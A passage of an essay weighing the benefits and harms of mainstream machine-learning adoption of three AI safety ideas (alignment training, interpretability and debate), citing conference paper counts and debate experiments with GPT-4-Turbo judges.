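The balance of benefit and harm differs for each of the three ideas, and for alignment nearly every part of it is disputed. The count of conference papers includes 457 on alignment training between 2019 and 2026, compared with 164 on scalable oversight and 34 on scheming and deception. Some of the 457 surely help with stronger systems, since scalable oversight often relies on the same training methods. But the same adoption also made chatbots easier to sell and gave the field a reassuring word. The growth in original work is better documented than the harm, which favours calling the result a success, though the effect on competition, which nobody has estimated well, could still reverse that judgement.

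Adoption did more good and less harm in interpretability. It was the largest subject in the same count, with 657 papers. A method for reading a model's internal state can help an auditor even if its inventor only wanted to debug a medical classifier. There was also little harm to weigh against this benefit, since Habryka's complaint was about RLHF, and no one in that discussion claimed that interpretability had made chatbots profitable. But safety researchers can't take credit for all the growth, and interpretability has not become central to decisions about releasing models. Anthropic wrote that a "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models had further reassured it, but it relied mainly on other evidence.

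Debate is hardly a case of adoption, since the mainstream methods mostly had other origins. Those methods do little for a judge who knows less than the debaters, so the other researchers' work is of almost no use to safety debate. It probably did almost no harm either, apart from some confusion over the name. Safety debate gained much more from the commercial growth of language models. The debaters that finally helped judges in the experiments of Khan and colleagues were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a product of the race that Habryka thought RLHF had accelerated.
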